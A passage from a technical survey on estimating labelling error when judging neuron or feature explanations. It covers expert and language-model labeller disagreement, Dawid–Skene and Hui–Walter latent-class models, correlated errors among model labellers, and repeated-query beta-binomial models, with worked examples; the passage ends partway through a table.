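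The closest evidence for features comes from Kim and colleagues, who had three experts sort sparse-autoencoder features by cause of failure. A classifier extrapolated further labels from each expert's judgements. Each expert's labels, combined with the classifier's, had an F1-score between 0.37 and 0.41. Pooling all three experts' labels raised the score to 0.62. Most of the gain came from replacing the classifier's labels with another expert's, which added a net 158 correct labels across the three sessions. Majority votes among the experts added only 9.

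Pairs of experts agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.48 to 0.66. They differed mainly in how strictly they judged whether a feature was well-explained. Kim and colleagues suggest sending only borderline features to further experts and recording each decision in a shared set of instructions.

### Ambiguity or error?

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) questions the assumption, built into shared instructions, that a disputed case has one right answer. Annotators may have different but equally defensible interpretations, so the paper gives each annotator their own "true" label for each item. Disagreement then comes from differences between these interpretations and from errors in how consistently people express them.

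This matters for features because many concepts have no sharp boundary. People could reasonably disagree about whether a faded sofa is "vintage". If a feature is strongly active on antiques and weakly active on faded sofas, soft labels may fit it better than majority labels, which would discard information about the feature by treating a six-to-four vote as unanimous.

The argument for a single standard is that an explanation should mean the same thing to everyone who uses it. If one reader takes "vehicle" to include bicycles and another doesn't, they will expect different behaviour from the same feature. Scores are also hard to compare across studies if each group of labellers has its own idea of the concept. Many disagreements end once someone writes a better definition. He et al. treat disagreement as a sign of an unclear rule, and their results support this view. But even after months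 of discussion, the experts in their study had agreed on more than one label for 6.1% of the test remarks.

Asking the same people again can help to separate the two sources. Someone who changes their answer has probably made a slip, while someone who repeats it may interpret the concept differently or may hold a mistaken belief, such as that newts are lizards. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes an approach that could distinguish the last two cases. Annotators explain their labels, and a second round of judgements checks whether the explanations are valid. "It has the shape of a lizard" would not be a valid reason to label a newt a lizard, but "it carries people" would be a defensible reason to label a bicycle a vehicle.

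For concrete concepts, a written definition and a single answer seem best. Soft labels make more sense where people still disagree after reading the definition and can give good reasons for their answers.

### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

Vote entropy cannot detect errors that all labellers share, because it is zero whenever the panel is unanimous. If every labeller marks a tank as an arcade machine, perhaps because they learned from similar data, the image will never appear on the list of disputed cases.

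Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, looked for other warning signs in panels of 5 to 17 language models that choose between two answers. On five benchmarks with known results, the majority answer was wrong in 19% to 37% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Their method uses the probability that each model assigns to an answer, which contains more information than its vote. A statistical model predicts this probability from the other models' responses and from each model's habits. It then looks for three warning signs:

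- The panel's predicted preference is close to even.
- Individual models are uncertain, or their probabilities differ from the predictions.
- The models' probabilities tend to shift when the answers appear in a different order or the instructions change.

The method converts each sign into a percentile z between 0 and 1, relative to other items from the same benchmark, and combines them into a risk score:

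risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

A single extreme sign is enough to produce a high risk. In one case from Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, all the models chose the answer that the human had rejected. The vote entropy was zero, but the third sign was near its maximum and the risk was 0.967. (Two of the benchmarks had no altered versions of the questions, so the score used only the first two signs there.)

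Averaged over the five benchmarks, the majority vote was wrong in 27% of cases. It was wrong in about 20% of the half with the lowest vote entropy, and in 15% of the half with the lowest risk score.

A stricter test compared only cases in which the same models had voted the same way. Vote entropy cannot distinguish such cases, so its AUC for separating wrong decisions from right ones is 0.5. The risk score reached 0.693, which is clearly better than chance but leaves many wrong decisions undetected. Some of the "wrong" decisions on Chatbot Arena may be differences in taste, because the reference there is a human preference.

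Ba and colleagues did not test the method on concept labels. A simple version for features would query each labeller twice about each image, with the candidate phrases in a different order, and treat any label that changes as doubtful even if the panel was unanimous. A labeller that makes the same mistake both times would still pass, so the experts should also check a random sample of the images on which all the labellers agreed.

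## Latent-class models: estimating error rates without true labels

Agreement between labellers is a poor substitute for their error rates, partly because it depends on how common the concept is. Suppose two crowd workers each err 13% of the time, independently of each other. If half of the pictures show a lizard, their kappa is 0.55. If only one in a hundred does, their kappa falls to 0.05, even though their error rates are the same. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, therefore prefer to estimate the error rates directly where the data allow it.

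A latent-class model can estimate labellers' error rates without any true labels. It treats the true label as unobserved and estimates the prevalence and error rates that best explain how often each combination of answers occurs. Medical and survey researchers have used such models for decades, but fitting them to labels for neuron explanations has so far only been proposed.

### The Dawid–Skene model

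Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the standard version for medical records, where the entries about a patient can be wrong. It makes three assumptions:

- Each input has one true label, which nobody observes.
- Each labeller has a table of error rates, which gives the probability of every possible answer for every true label. For yes-or-no labels, the table contains only the labeller's sensitivity and specificity.
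- The labellers' errors are unrelated once the true label is fixed (conditional independence).

Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if labeller j says that input i has the concept, and 0 otherwise. If the concept is present, the probability of all the answers to input i is

Pᵢ = ∏ⱼ Seⱼ^yᵢⱼ · (1 − Seⱼ)^(1−yᵢⱼ)

and if it is absent, the probability is

Nᵢ = ∏ⱼ (1 − Spⱼ)^yᵢⱼ · Spⱼ^(1−yᵢⱼ)

Since the true label is hidden, the model averages over both possibilities. The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product over all inputs:

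L = ∏ᵢ [ π · Pᵢ + (1 − π) · Nᵢ ]

The best estimates are the values of π, Se and Sp that make L as large as possible.

### Alternating between labels and error rates

If we knew the true labels, we could calculate the error rates by counting. If we knew the error rates, we could calculate the probability of each true label with Bayes' rule. The expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between these two calculations. The E-step (expectation) uses the current error rates to find the probability pᵢ that input i has the concept:

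pᵢ = π · Pᵢ / [ π · Pᵢ + (1 − π) · Nᵢ ]

The M-step (maximization) then counts again, with each input counting as present to the degree pᵢ:

- π = the average of all pᵢ
- Seⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢ yᵢⱼ / Σᵢ pᵢ
- Spⱼ = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − yᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

The crowd study's Bayesian aggregation amounts to a single E-step with one error rate for everyone and a prior chosen in advance.

For example, suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 images have a concept. Labeller A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, B has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and C has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8. The table shows how often each combination of answers would occur on average, and the probability that the concept is present according to the algorithm when it starts from a majority vote.

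| A | B | C | Images | Majority vote | After one E-step | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1,024 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| yes | yes | no | 496 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| yes | no | yes | 396 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| no | yes | yes | 256 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| yes | no | no | 684 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| no | yes | no | 624 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| no | no | yes | 1,324 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| no | no | no | 5,196 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

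The majority vote gives estimates of 21.7% for the prevalence and 0.77 for C's sensitivity. One round later the estimates are 21.0% and 0.72, and they eventually converge to the true values, 20% and 0.70. By then, a "no" from A slightly outweighs "yes" labels from B and C combined, because A is the most accurate of the three. A perfect feature would have a correlation of 0.73 with A's labels, 0.83 with the majority vote and 0.87 with the final probabilities.

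A vote count shows how many labellers said "yes" but not which ones, so "yes" votes from A and B look the same as "yes" votes from B and C. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) makes the same point about panels of different language models. A count is a natural summary when researchers instead ask one model several equivalent versions of a question.

Leaving out the prevalence is a serious mistake for rare concepts. The version of the algorithm printed in *SkillAggregation* (2024), which combines the verdicts of language models, omits the prevalence π from its E-step and so treats both answers as equally likely beforehand. If 1% of pictures show a lizard and three workers, each with an error rate of 13%, vote two to one for "lizard", this version gives a probability of 87%, whereas including the prevalence gives 6%.

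Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) point out in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* that the algorithm is only certain to reach a local maximum, which is better than all nearby values but not necessarily the best overall. Dawid and Skene are therefore a little generous in calling it a "slow but sure way" of finding the best estimates, so it is sensible to run the algorithm from several starting points.

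### How many labellers are enough?

Each labeller adds two unknowns, a sensitivity and a specificity, and the prevalence adds one more. The data are the frequencies of the possible answer combinations. These add up to 1, so the last frequency follows from the others.

| Labellers | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

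With two labellers, very different explanations can fit the data equally well. In the example, A labels 26% of the images positive, B labels 24% positive, and both label the same 15.2% positive. These figures fit the true prevalence of 20%, but they also fit a prevalence of 41% with labellers that never raise a false alarm and have sensitivities of 0.63 and 0.58. No amount of extra data from the same two labellers would show which explanation is right.

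Researchers with only two labellers often assume that one of them is always right, which exaggerates the other's errors. If they treated B's labels as the truth, A's sensitivity would appear to be 0.63 instead of 0.90. The same thing happens when researchers judge a good image labeller against unreliable crowd labels.

Three labellers provide only as many frequencies as there are unknowns, so the model normally fits the data perfectly whether or not its assumptions hold. Four labellers provide six more frequencies than unknowns, which makes it possible to test how well the model fits. Walter and Irwig recommend three to five observers to balance having enough information against keeping the calculation manageable, though computing time matters much less now than it did in 1988.

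### Solving for the error rates

For three labellers, we can also find the solution directly from their covariances. As before, a labeller's average answer is J higher when the concept is present than when it is absent. If the errors are conditionally independent, two labellers' answers vary together only because the true label varies, and so

cov(i, j) = π(1 − π) · Jᵢ · Jⱼ

The third joint central moment, T, is the average product of all three labellers' deviations from their own averages. By the same reasoning,

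T = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) · J₁ · J₂ · J₃

Jaffe and colleagues used equations of this kind for three or more classifiers. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) give the solution for three language-model judges in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*.

In the example, the covariances are 0.0896 for A and B, 0.064 for A and C, and 0.056 for B and C, and T is 0.02688. Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances cancels all the J's and leaves only the prevalence:

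T² / (0.0896 · 0.064 · 0.056) = 2.25 = (1 − 2π)² / π(1 − π)

Because (1 − 2π)² equals 1 − 4π(1 − π), this gives

π(1 − π) = 1 / (2.25 + 4) = 0.16

so π is either 0.2 or 0.8. If the labellers are better than chance, T is positive only when the prevalence is below one half, so π = 0.2. The covariances then give each labeller's J:

- J_A² = 0.0896 · 0.064 / (0.16 · 0.056) = 0.64, so J_A = 0.8
- J_B² = 0.0896 · 0.056 / (0.16 · 0.064) = 0.49, so J_B = 0.7
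- J_C² = 0.064 · 0.056 / (0.16 · 0.0896) = 0.25, so J_C = 0.5

We can use the share of "yes" answers to calculate sensitivity and specificity separately. A labels 26% of images "yes", so its false-positive rate is 0.26 − 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.10. Its specificity is therefore 0.90, and its sensitivity is 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90.

### Labellers must beat chance

The data are equally consistent with a prevalence of 0.8 and J values of −0.8, −0.7 and −0.5. In that solution, "present" and "absent" are swapped, and all three labellers are usually wrong. To rule it out, we have to assume that the labellers do better than chance. Jaffe and colleagues assume this only of a majority of the labellers.

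The assumption is reasonable for most concepts but can fail for some. If several image–text models all pick out bearded faces for the phrase "no beard", their J for that phrase is negative. Fitting the latent-class model would then give high accuracy estimates for these labellers and the opposite of the true labels.

Labellers that barely beat chance cause a different problem. *Vision-Language Model Ensembles Achieve Human-Expert Accuracy for Galaxy Merger Classification* (2026) reports an average sensitivity of 54.7% and specificity of 53.8% for 15 combinations of model and prompt, which gives a J of 0.085. If two such labellers labelled a concept that is present in 20% of images, the covariance between them would be about 0.001. With 10,000 images, the sampling error of that covariance would be about 0.0025, too large to reliably distinguish the covariance from zero.

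The galaxy study also shows that error rates depend on both the model and its prompt. Changing the prompt shifted Qwen3-VL's error rates by up to about 71 percentage points. Anyone who rewords the prompt therefore has to estimate the rates again.

### Two labellers and two groups

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a way to use only two labellers. They applied both tests to two groups of people with different disease prevalences. Each group supplies three free frequencies, for a total of six. If each test has the same error rates in both groups, there are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences.

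Their example uses two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The two groups were 555 people from a school district and 1,322 people from a sanatorium study.

| | Both positive | Only Mantoux positive | Only Tine positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

From these eight numbers, Hui and Walter estimated prevalences of 2.7% and 71.7%, and sensitivities of 96.6% for Mantoux and 96.9% for Tine. They could check the sensitivities against an earlier study that gave both tests to 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis and found 97.0% for Mantoux and 96.7% for Tine.

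Slote and Lee (2024) adapted the method to machine-learning classifiers in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*. They note that the formula sometimes has no usable solution, and one then has to search numerically for the best permissible values.

### Splitting the inputs by activation

For a feature, the two obvious groups are the inputs on which it is active and the inputs on which it is inactive. If the explanation is good, the concept is much more common in the active group. The estimated prevalence in the active group is the explanation's score recall, corrected for labelling errors. Combining it with the prevalence in the inactive group and the group sizes also gives the corrected score precision and IoU.

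This application is a proposal. The closest published method is in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026), which assesses whether a classifier's predicted probabilities are accurate when two fallible annotators supply the labels. It uses examples with high and low predicted probabilities as the two groups. For a feature, activation would replace the predicted probability.

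Hanada and Futami explicitly assume that, for a given true label, the annotators' error rates do not vary with the prediction. For a feature, this means that labelling errors must not depend on its activation once the true label is fixed. The method therefore does not account for activation-dependent errors, the kind that most easily lead to a wrong explanation.

The earlier duck example shows how badly this can go wrong. The feature is active on 1,000 images of water, 90 of which show a duck, and inactive on 9,000 images, 10 of which do. Suppose that two labellers find every duck, but each also marks "duck" on 60% of the water images without one and on 1% of the other images without one. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each group. Solving the six equations gives these results:

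| | True value | Hui–Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active images with a duck | 9% | 97% |
| Share of inactive images with a duck | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Sensitivity | 1 | 0.66 |
| Specificity on active images | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Specificity on inactive images | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| IoU of "duck" | 0.09 | 0.95 |

The labels on inactive images imply that false positives are rare. Since the model allows only one false-positive rate, nearly all the "duck" labels on active images must then count as correct, and the labellers' disagreements must count as missed ducks. One labeller's uncorrected labels would give "duck" an IoU of 0.58, so the correction moves the score further from the truth. The quality of the fit doesn't reveal this error, because six unknowns can match six frequencies exactly.

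Language-model judges can have error rates that differ between groups. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that assessed whether AI agents had completed web tasks. The judges' sensitivity was 0.84 to 0.88 for the shortest third of the agents' recorded runs, but only 0.18 to 0.48 for the longest third. Length may not be the cause of this difference, but it would be wrong to assume a single sensitivity for all runs.

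With two labellers, dividing the inputs into three levels of activation would give nine frequencies for estimating seven unknowns. The two extra frequencies would allow a test of the model, though a good fit would not prove that each labeller's error rates are the same at every level.

With three labellers, we can drop the assumption of equal error rates. The Dawid–Skene model can then estimate separate error rates for active and inactive inputs, and Ameur and colleagues' solution also lets error rates vary with the kind of input. In the duck example, a third labeller of the same kind would in principle let us recover the true value of 9%, but 1,000 active images would be too few, since each covariance would be about 0.013 with a sampling error of 0.007. The labellers' errors would still have to be independent within each group.

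### Two language models and 400 human labels

Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, used Dawid–Skene to sort 35,278 code comments that mention help from an AI tool. Two open-weight language models assigned each comment to one of six kinds of task, such as writing new code or fixing bugs, or marked it as a false match. The models disagreed on 11,781 comments, a third of them.

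Two labellers with seven possible answers each give 48 free frequencies, but the model has 90 unknowns, so the answers alone cannot determine the error rates. Al Mujahid and colleagues therefore used 400 human-labelled comments to set the starting values of the EM algorithm. On another 100 human-labelled comments kept for testing, the combined labels had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.70 with the human labels, not far below the 0.76 between the two human annotators before they discussed their differences.

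The totals are less reassuring because they differ between the human-labelled sample and the full dataset. Among comments with an identifiable task, improving existing code made up 5% of the sample but 16% of the dataset, while fixing bugs made up 6.5% of the sample but 1.5% of the dataset. The shares should have been similar, since the sample was drawn randomly from the same collection and balanced by programming language. Al Mujahid and colleagues interpret these shares as facts about how developers use AI, but labelling errors seem a more likely explanation for the difference. When human labels only set the starting point, the estimates can still drift as the algorithm processes tens of thousands of unlabelled comments.

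A shift of this kind would directly change neuron explanation scores. A concept whose estimated prevalence triples has gained many positive labels, but agreement on 100 test items can easily remain high when most of them belong to one common category.

The method can still reveal systematic mistakes without human labels. In *BayesPath* (2026), a model classifies the organ in each of several views of a tissue slide. Dawid–Skene recovered the model's main confusions, such as mistaking heart for muscle. Because views of the same slide are not independent evidence, *BayesPath* gives all the votes on a slide the combined weight of one vote.

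### AGORA and small evaluation sets

Error tables grow quickly when labellers give ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. On a five-point scale, each labeller's table has 25 cells, and a set of 50 items leaves most of them nearly empty. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, replaces the table with a model from educational testing, where a student's ability and the difficulty of the questions explain the answers. Each item i has a hidden quality θᵢ on a continuous scale, and the probability that judge j gives it a rating of at least k is

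P(rating ≥ k) = σ(αⱼθᵢ − βⱼₖ)

where σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The number αⱼ measures how strongly the judge's ratings follow the hidden quality, and the thresholds βⱼₖ describe how strict the judge is. A judge with an α near zero has almost no influence on the result. On a five-point scale, this takes five numbers per judge.

Ahn tested AGORA with five language-model judges on summaries (SummEval), chatbot replies (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22). The table shows the rank correlation between the combined ratings and human ratings.

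| Method | SummEval, all 1,600 | SummEval, 50 | Topical-Chat, all 360 | Topical-Chat, 50 | WMT22, all 19,725 | WMT22, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.672 | 0.668 | 0.416 | 0.402 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.555 | 0.529 | 0.695 | 0.678 | 0.423 | 0.399 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.426 | 0.409 |

With all the data, Dawid–Skene clearly beat the plain average and nearly matched AGORA on two of the three collections. With 50 items, it lost most of its advantage on summaries and fell slightly below the average on translations. In 30 other randomly chosen panels of five judges, also with 50 items, it did worse than the average on all three collections.

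AGORA's lead over the average was often small in those panels (0.518 against 0.510 on summaries). It helped most when the judges differed greatly in quality. When Ahn added as many as eight judges that gave random ratings, the plain average's score on summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562.

For yes-or-no concept labels, AGORA needs as many parameters per judge as Dawid–Skene. AGORA uses one α and one threshold, while Dawid–Skene uses a sensitivity and a specificity. AGORA is more promising for graded labels, such as the predictions from 0 to 10 in simulation tests, where it would replace a table of 121 cells with 11 numbers.

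### Rare concepts

Adding more images doesn't help much to estimate sensitivity if few of them show the concept. In an example from Walter and Irwig, three radiologists checked chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The model estimated a prevalence of 5.4%, or about 91 men. The first radiologist's estimated specificity was 0.989, with a standard error of 0.004, but the estimated sensitivity was 0.765, with a standard error of 0.112. The true sensitivity could plausibly lie between 0.55 and 0.98.

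Most concepts in a probing dataset are rarer still. If the lizard workers labelled 1,000 images at a prevalence of 1%, the covariance between two workers' labels would be 0.0054, with a sampling error of 0.0041. The estimated covariance for each pair would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of being negative, and the direct solution could then fail.

Choosing images that are likely to contain the concept, as the crowd study did with SigLIP, makes the estimates much more precise. If half of the 1,000 images showed a lizard, the covariance would be 0.137, with a sampling error of 0.007. But the images without a lizard would be the ones that SigLIP scored as most lizard-like. If workers also tend to mistake them for lizards, the estimated specificity will be lower than the workers' specificity on ordinary images.

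Sparse data can also produce estimates that are far too confident. In Dawid and Skene's own example, five anaesthetists rated 45 patients on a four-point scale, and the model has 63 unknowns. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) point out in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that the EM algorithm often sets error rates to exactly 0 or 1 in such cases. A labeller who recognised all five known lizards would get a sensitivity of 1, and a single "no" from that labeller would then rule out a lizard, whatever the others answered.

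Their software avoids this with a prior that acts roughly like eight earlier ratings, 60% of them correct. The labeller with five correct answers would then have an estimated sensitivity of (5 + 4.8) / (5 + 8), or about 0.75.

### One model per concept, or shared error rates?

An explanation method may have to compare 1,000 candidate concepts. Fitting a separate model of three labellers for each concept means estimating 7,000 numbers, and many of the estimates for rare concepts would be very unreliable. Assuming each labeller has the same sensitivity and specificity for every concept reduces the total to 1,006: six error rates and 1,000 prevalences.

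If each labeller had the same error rates for every concept, two labellers would be enough, because any two concepts with different prevalences could serve as the two groups in the Hui–Walter design. But this assumption is hard to defend, because labellers recognise some concepts much better than others.

Partial pooling is a compromise that gives each concept its own error rates but treats them as draws from a common distribution, whose average and spread the model also estimates. Pooling moves the estimates for concepts with little data towards the average and has little effect on those for concepts with plenty. Pullin and colleagues describe a model that pools across labellers in this way, and cite evidence that it generally predicts better than the original Dawid–Skene model. The same method could be used across concepts.

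Partial pooling still makes an unusually difficult rare concept look easier than it is, because the concept has too few positive images to move its estimate far from the average. Pooling only within a group of similar concepts, such as bird species or materials, should reduce this bias. For the few top-ranked candidates, it would be better to collect enough labels to fit each one separately.

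## When labellers share their errors

The standard latent-class model assumes that labellers' errors are unrelated once the true label is fixed. Labelling models often make the same mistakes on the same inputs, which violates this assumption. Their agreement then looks like strong evidence even when they are all wrong.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Most models learn from overlapping collections of web text and captioned images. If captions of ponds often mention ducks, every model that trains on them can learn to associate ponds with ducks. Developers also train models on the answers of other models (distillation), which copies mistakes directly. Ambiguous wording can also mislead all labellers at once. If an explainer writes "crane" for a feature that responds to the bird, labellers that interpret the word as the machine will all mark the wrong pictures.

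Multimodal language models may also share an image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) found that these models tend to fail on the same visual patterns as CLIP, such as the direction an object faces. The link was strong for two models that use CLIP's encoder.

The encoder can't be the whole explanation, though. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of a picture that a question was about and measured how much six models' answers changed. Depending on the model and the test, 40% to 97% of the answers hardly changed. Blurring tended to have little effect on the same pictures across models (the average rank correlation was 0.40, and 0.37 between models from different families). Yet on a set of such pictures, a simple classifier could detect the blur from each model's encoder with 72% to 79% accuracy, while the model's top answer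 changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. The encoders had captured information about the blur, but the rest of the model made little use of it. A labeller like this could report a duck on a pond even after someone had blurred the duck.

### How often it happens

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often.

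Random choice is a lenient baseline for how often two models give the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are tempting to all models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead estimates the expected rate for two models from how often the other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. For a panel of labellers, it hardly matters whether a tempting option explains the agreement, since shared errors spoil the vote either way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

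Several studies convert the average correlation ρ between labellers' errors into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined models and prompts to check product labels for online shops. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models on questions about images, and calculated the effective number from the whole table of correlations rather than from the average correlation.

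| Study | Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open-weight models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Bugaud | 17 image models | 0.67 within families, 0.53 across | 2.5–3.6 |

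The effective number describes how much the average vote varies, but it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. The raw counts are easier to interpret. Kohli's nine models were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

More accurate models still share errors. The three models in the third row were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. People share errors too, though apparently less. Kohli estimated that ten people's votes are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kind of task.

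None of these studies measured labels for neuron explanations. The image questions come closest, and there the correlations were among the highest.

### Two similar models and one careful person

In the duck example, the labeller marked "duck" on 546 pictures of water without a duck. Suppose two similar image–text models both make exactly these mistakes, while a careful person finds 90 of the 100 ducks and makes no false marks.

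| Model A | Model B | Person | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 90 |
| yes | yes | no | 556 |
| no | no | no | 9,354 |

Majority vote keeps all 546 false ducks because the models outvote the person, so the IoU for "duck" stays at 0.63. With the person's labels alone, it would be 0.08, close to the true 0.09.

A latent-class model does no better. If the two labelling models' errors were independent, both would falsely mark the same image only about 30 times, so the true error rates fit the data badly. Another solution fits perfectly but makes the person, who is the most reliable labeller, look like the worst. In that solution, the concept is present in 646 images, the two labelling models are never wrong, and the person finds only 14% of the positives.

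The model estimates the one hidden yes-or-no property that best explains the agreement between labellers, and here that property is something like "looks like a place for ducks". Nothing in the calculation refers to ducks, because we add the concept's name afterwards.

This can happen even if the two models aren't identical. If they share 455 of their false duck labels and each makes 91 of its own, the estimated prevalence is 5.5% instead of the true 1%, and the person's estimated sensitivity is 0.16. Even if each model labelled pictures of water without a duck at random, independently of the other, the estimates would be 4.2% and 0.21, because both models would still err only on water. Using separate error rates for active and inactive images would fix the estimates when the models err independently, given enough data, but not when they share mistakes.

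### Correct error rates are not enough

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) show in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that a method that assumes labellers err independently can choose the wrong label with near-certainty, even if we know every labeller's true error rates.

In the duck example, when both models mark "duck" and the person doesn't, 10 of 556 images (1.8%) contain a duck. Bayes' rule, using the correct error rates but assuming independent errors, gives an estimate of 25%. Adding a third copy of the same model raises the estimate to 86%, although the copy provides no new information.

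Their remedy is to add a term for each pair of labellers. If yⱼ is 1 when labeller j says "yes" and 0 otherwise, the log-odds that the concept is present become

b₀ + Σⱼ aⱼyⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ bⱼₖyⱼyₖ

A negative bⱼₖ reduces the weight of a second "yes" that mostly repeats the first. If the labellers depend on each other in the same way whether or not the concept is present, the pair terms disappear and a weighted vote is enough, provided its weights account for the dependence. But estimating the weights and any pair terms without true labels still requires deciding which agreement to trust.

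### Asking one model ten times

Researchers often ask one language model the same question several times and treat the answers as separate votes. Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested this practice in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* by having seven open-weight models judge whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. They collected ten judgments per item under three prompts, 52,500 in total.

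The simplest latent-class model for such data counts the "yes" answers and assumes that every input with the same true label has the same chance of a "yes". If a labeller marks "duck" on 60% of water images that contain no duck, the model predicts about six "yes" answers out of ten for each of these images. But if the labeller's mistakes are consistent, 546 of the images will get ten "yes" answers and the other 364 will get none.

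The beta-binomial model allows for this by giving each input its own chance of a "yes". It draws this chance from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has an average of Se if the concept is present and 1 − Sp if it is absent. One extra parameter, ρ, sets how much the chance varies between inputs with the same true label. The chance doesn't vary when ρ = 0, as in the simpler model, and when ρ = 1 the labeller gives the same answer every time it labels a given input.

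This ρ is also the correlation between two answers about the same input, so the formula for effective votes applies again. On the half of the study with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, which makes ten answers worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For a model with ρ = 0.71, ten answers are worth 1.35 independent ones and twenty are worth 1.38, and no number of answers can be worth more than 1/ρ, or 1.41.

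Ignoring the correlation makes the labeller seem more accurate than it is. Most items get nearly all "yes" or nearly all "no" answers, and the simpler statistical model treats this consistency as accuracy. This pushes its estimates of both error rates towards zero, and consistent false positives are counted as real positives. The model underestimated the total error rate, 2 − Se − Sp, in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, with a median shortfall of 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate never contained the value calculated from human labels.

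The beta-binomial model's intervals contained that value in 90% of cases on the balanced data and 57% on a harder set. But the intervals on the balanced data had an average width of 0.53, which mostly reflected how little information the answers provided. The model also needs at least five answers per input, and it fails when the labeller is no better than chance.

It also works poorly when the correlation is very high. In simulations with a true total error rate of 0.25 and ten answers per input, the results were as follows:

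| ρ | Bias, simpler model | Bias, beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| 0.50 | −0.087 | −0.016 |
| 0.90 | −0.217 | −0.187 |

Asking the model the same question repeatedly cannot expose an error that it always makes. If it wrongly answers "yes" all ten times when asked whether a picture contains a duck, its answers are the same as ten correct answers about a picture that does contain one.

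### A range instead of a single number

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* drops the independence assumption. With no other assumption, any prevalence from 0 to 1 fits the data, because the labels might be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that positives get at least as many "yes" answers as negatives doesn't help, because the two groups could still get equally many.

Minimum levels of accuracy do narrow the range. Let q be the share of inputs that a labeller marks, and suppose we know that its sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b. The labeller marks at least a share a of the positives, so q ≥ aπ. It marks at most all the positives and a share 1 − b of the negatives, so q ≤ π + (1 − π)(1 − b). Rearranging gives

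(q + b − 1) / b ≤ π ≤ q / a

with any value below 0 or above 1 cut off.

π is the explanation's true score recall when applied to the images on which a feature is active. In the duck example, it is 0.09. Each model labels 636 of the 1,000 active images "duck", and the careful person labels 81.

| Labeller | Assumption on active images | Range for score recall |
|---|---|---|
| Either model | none | 0–1 |
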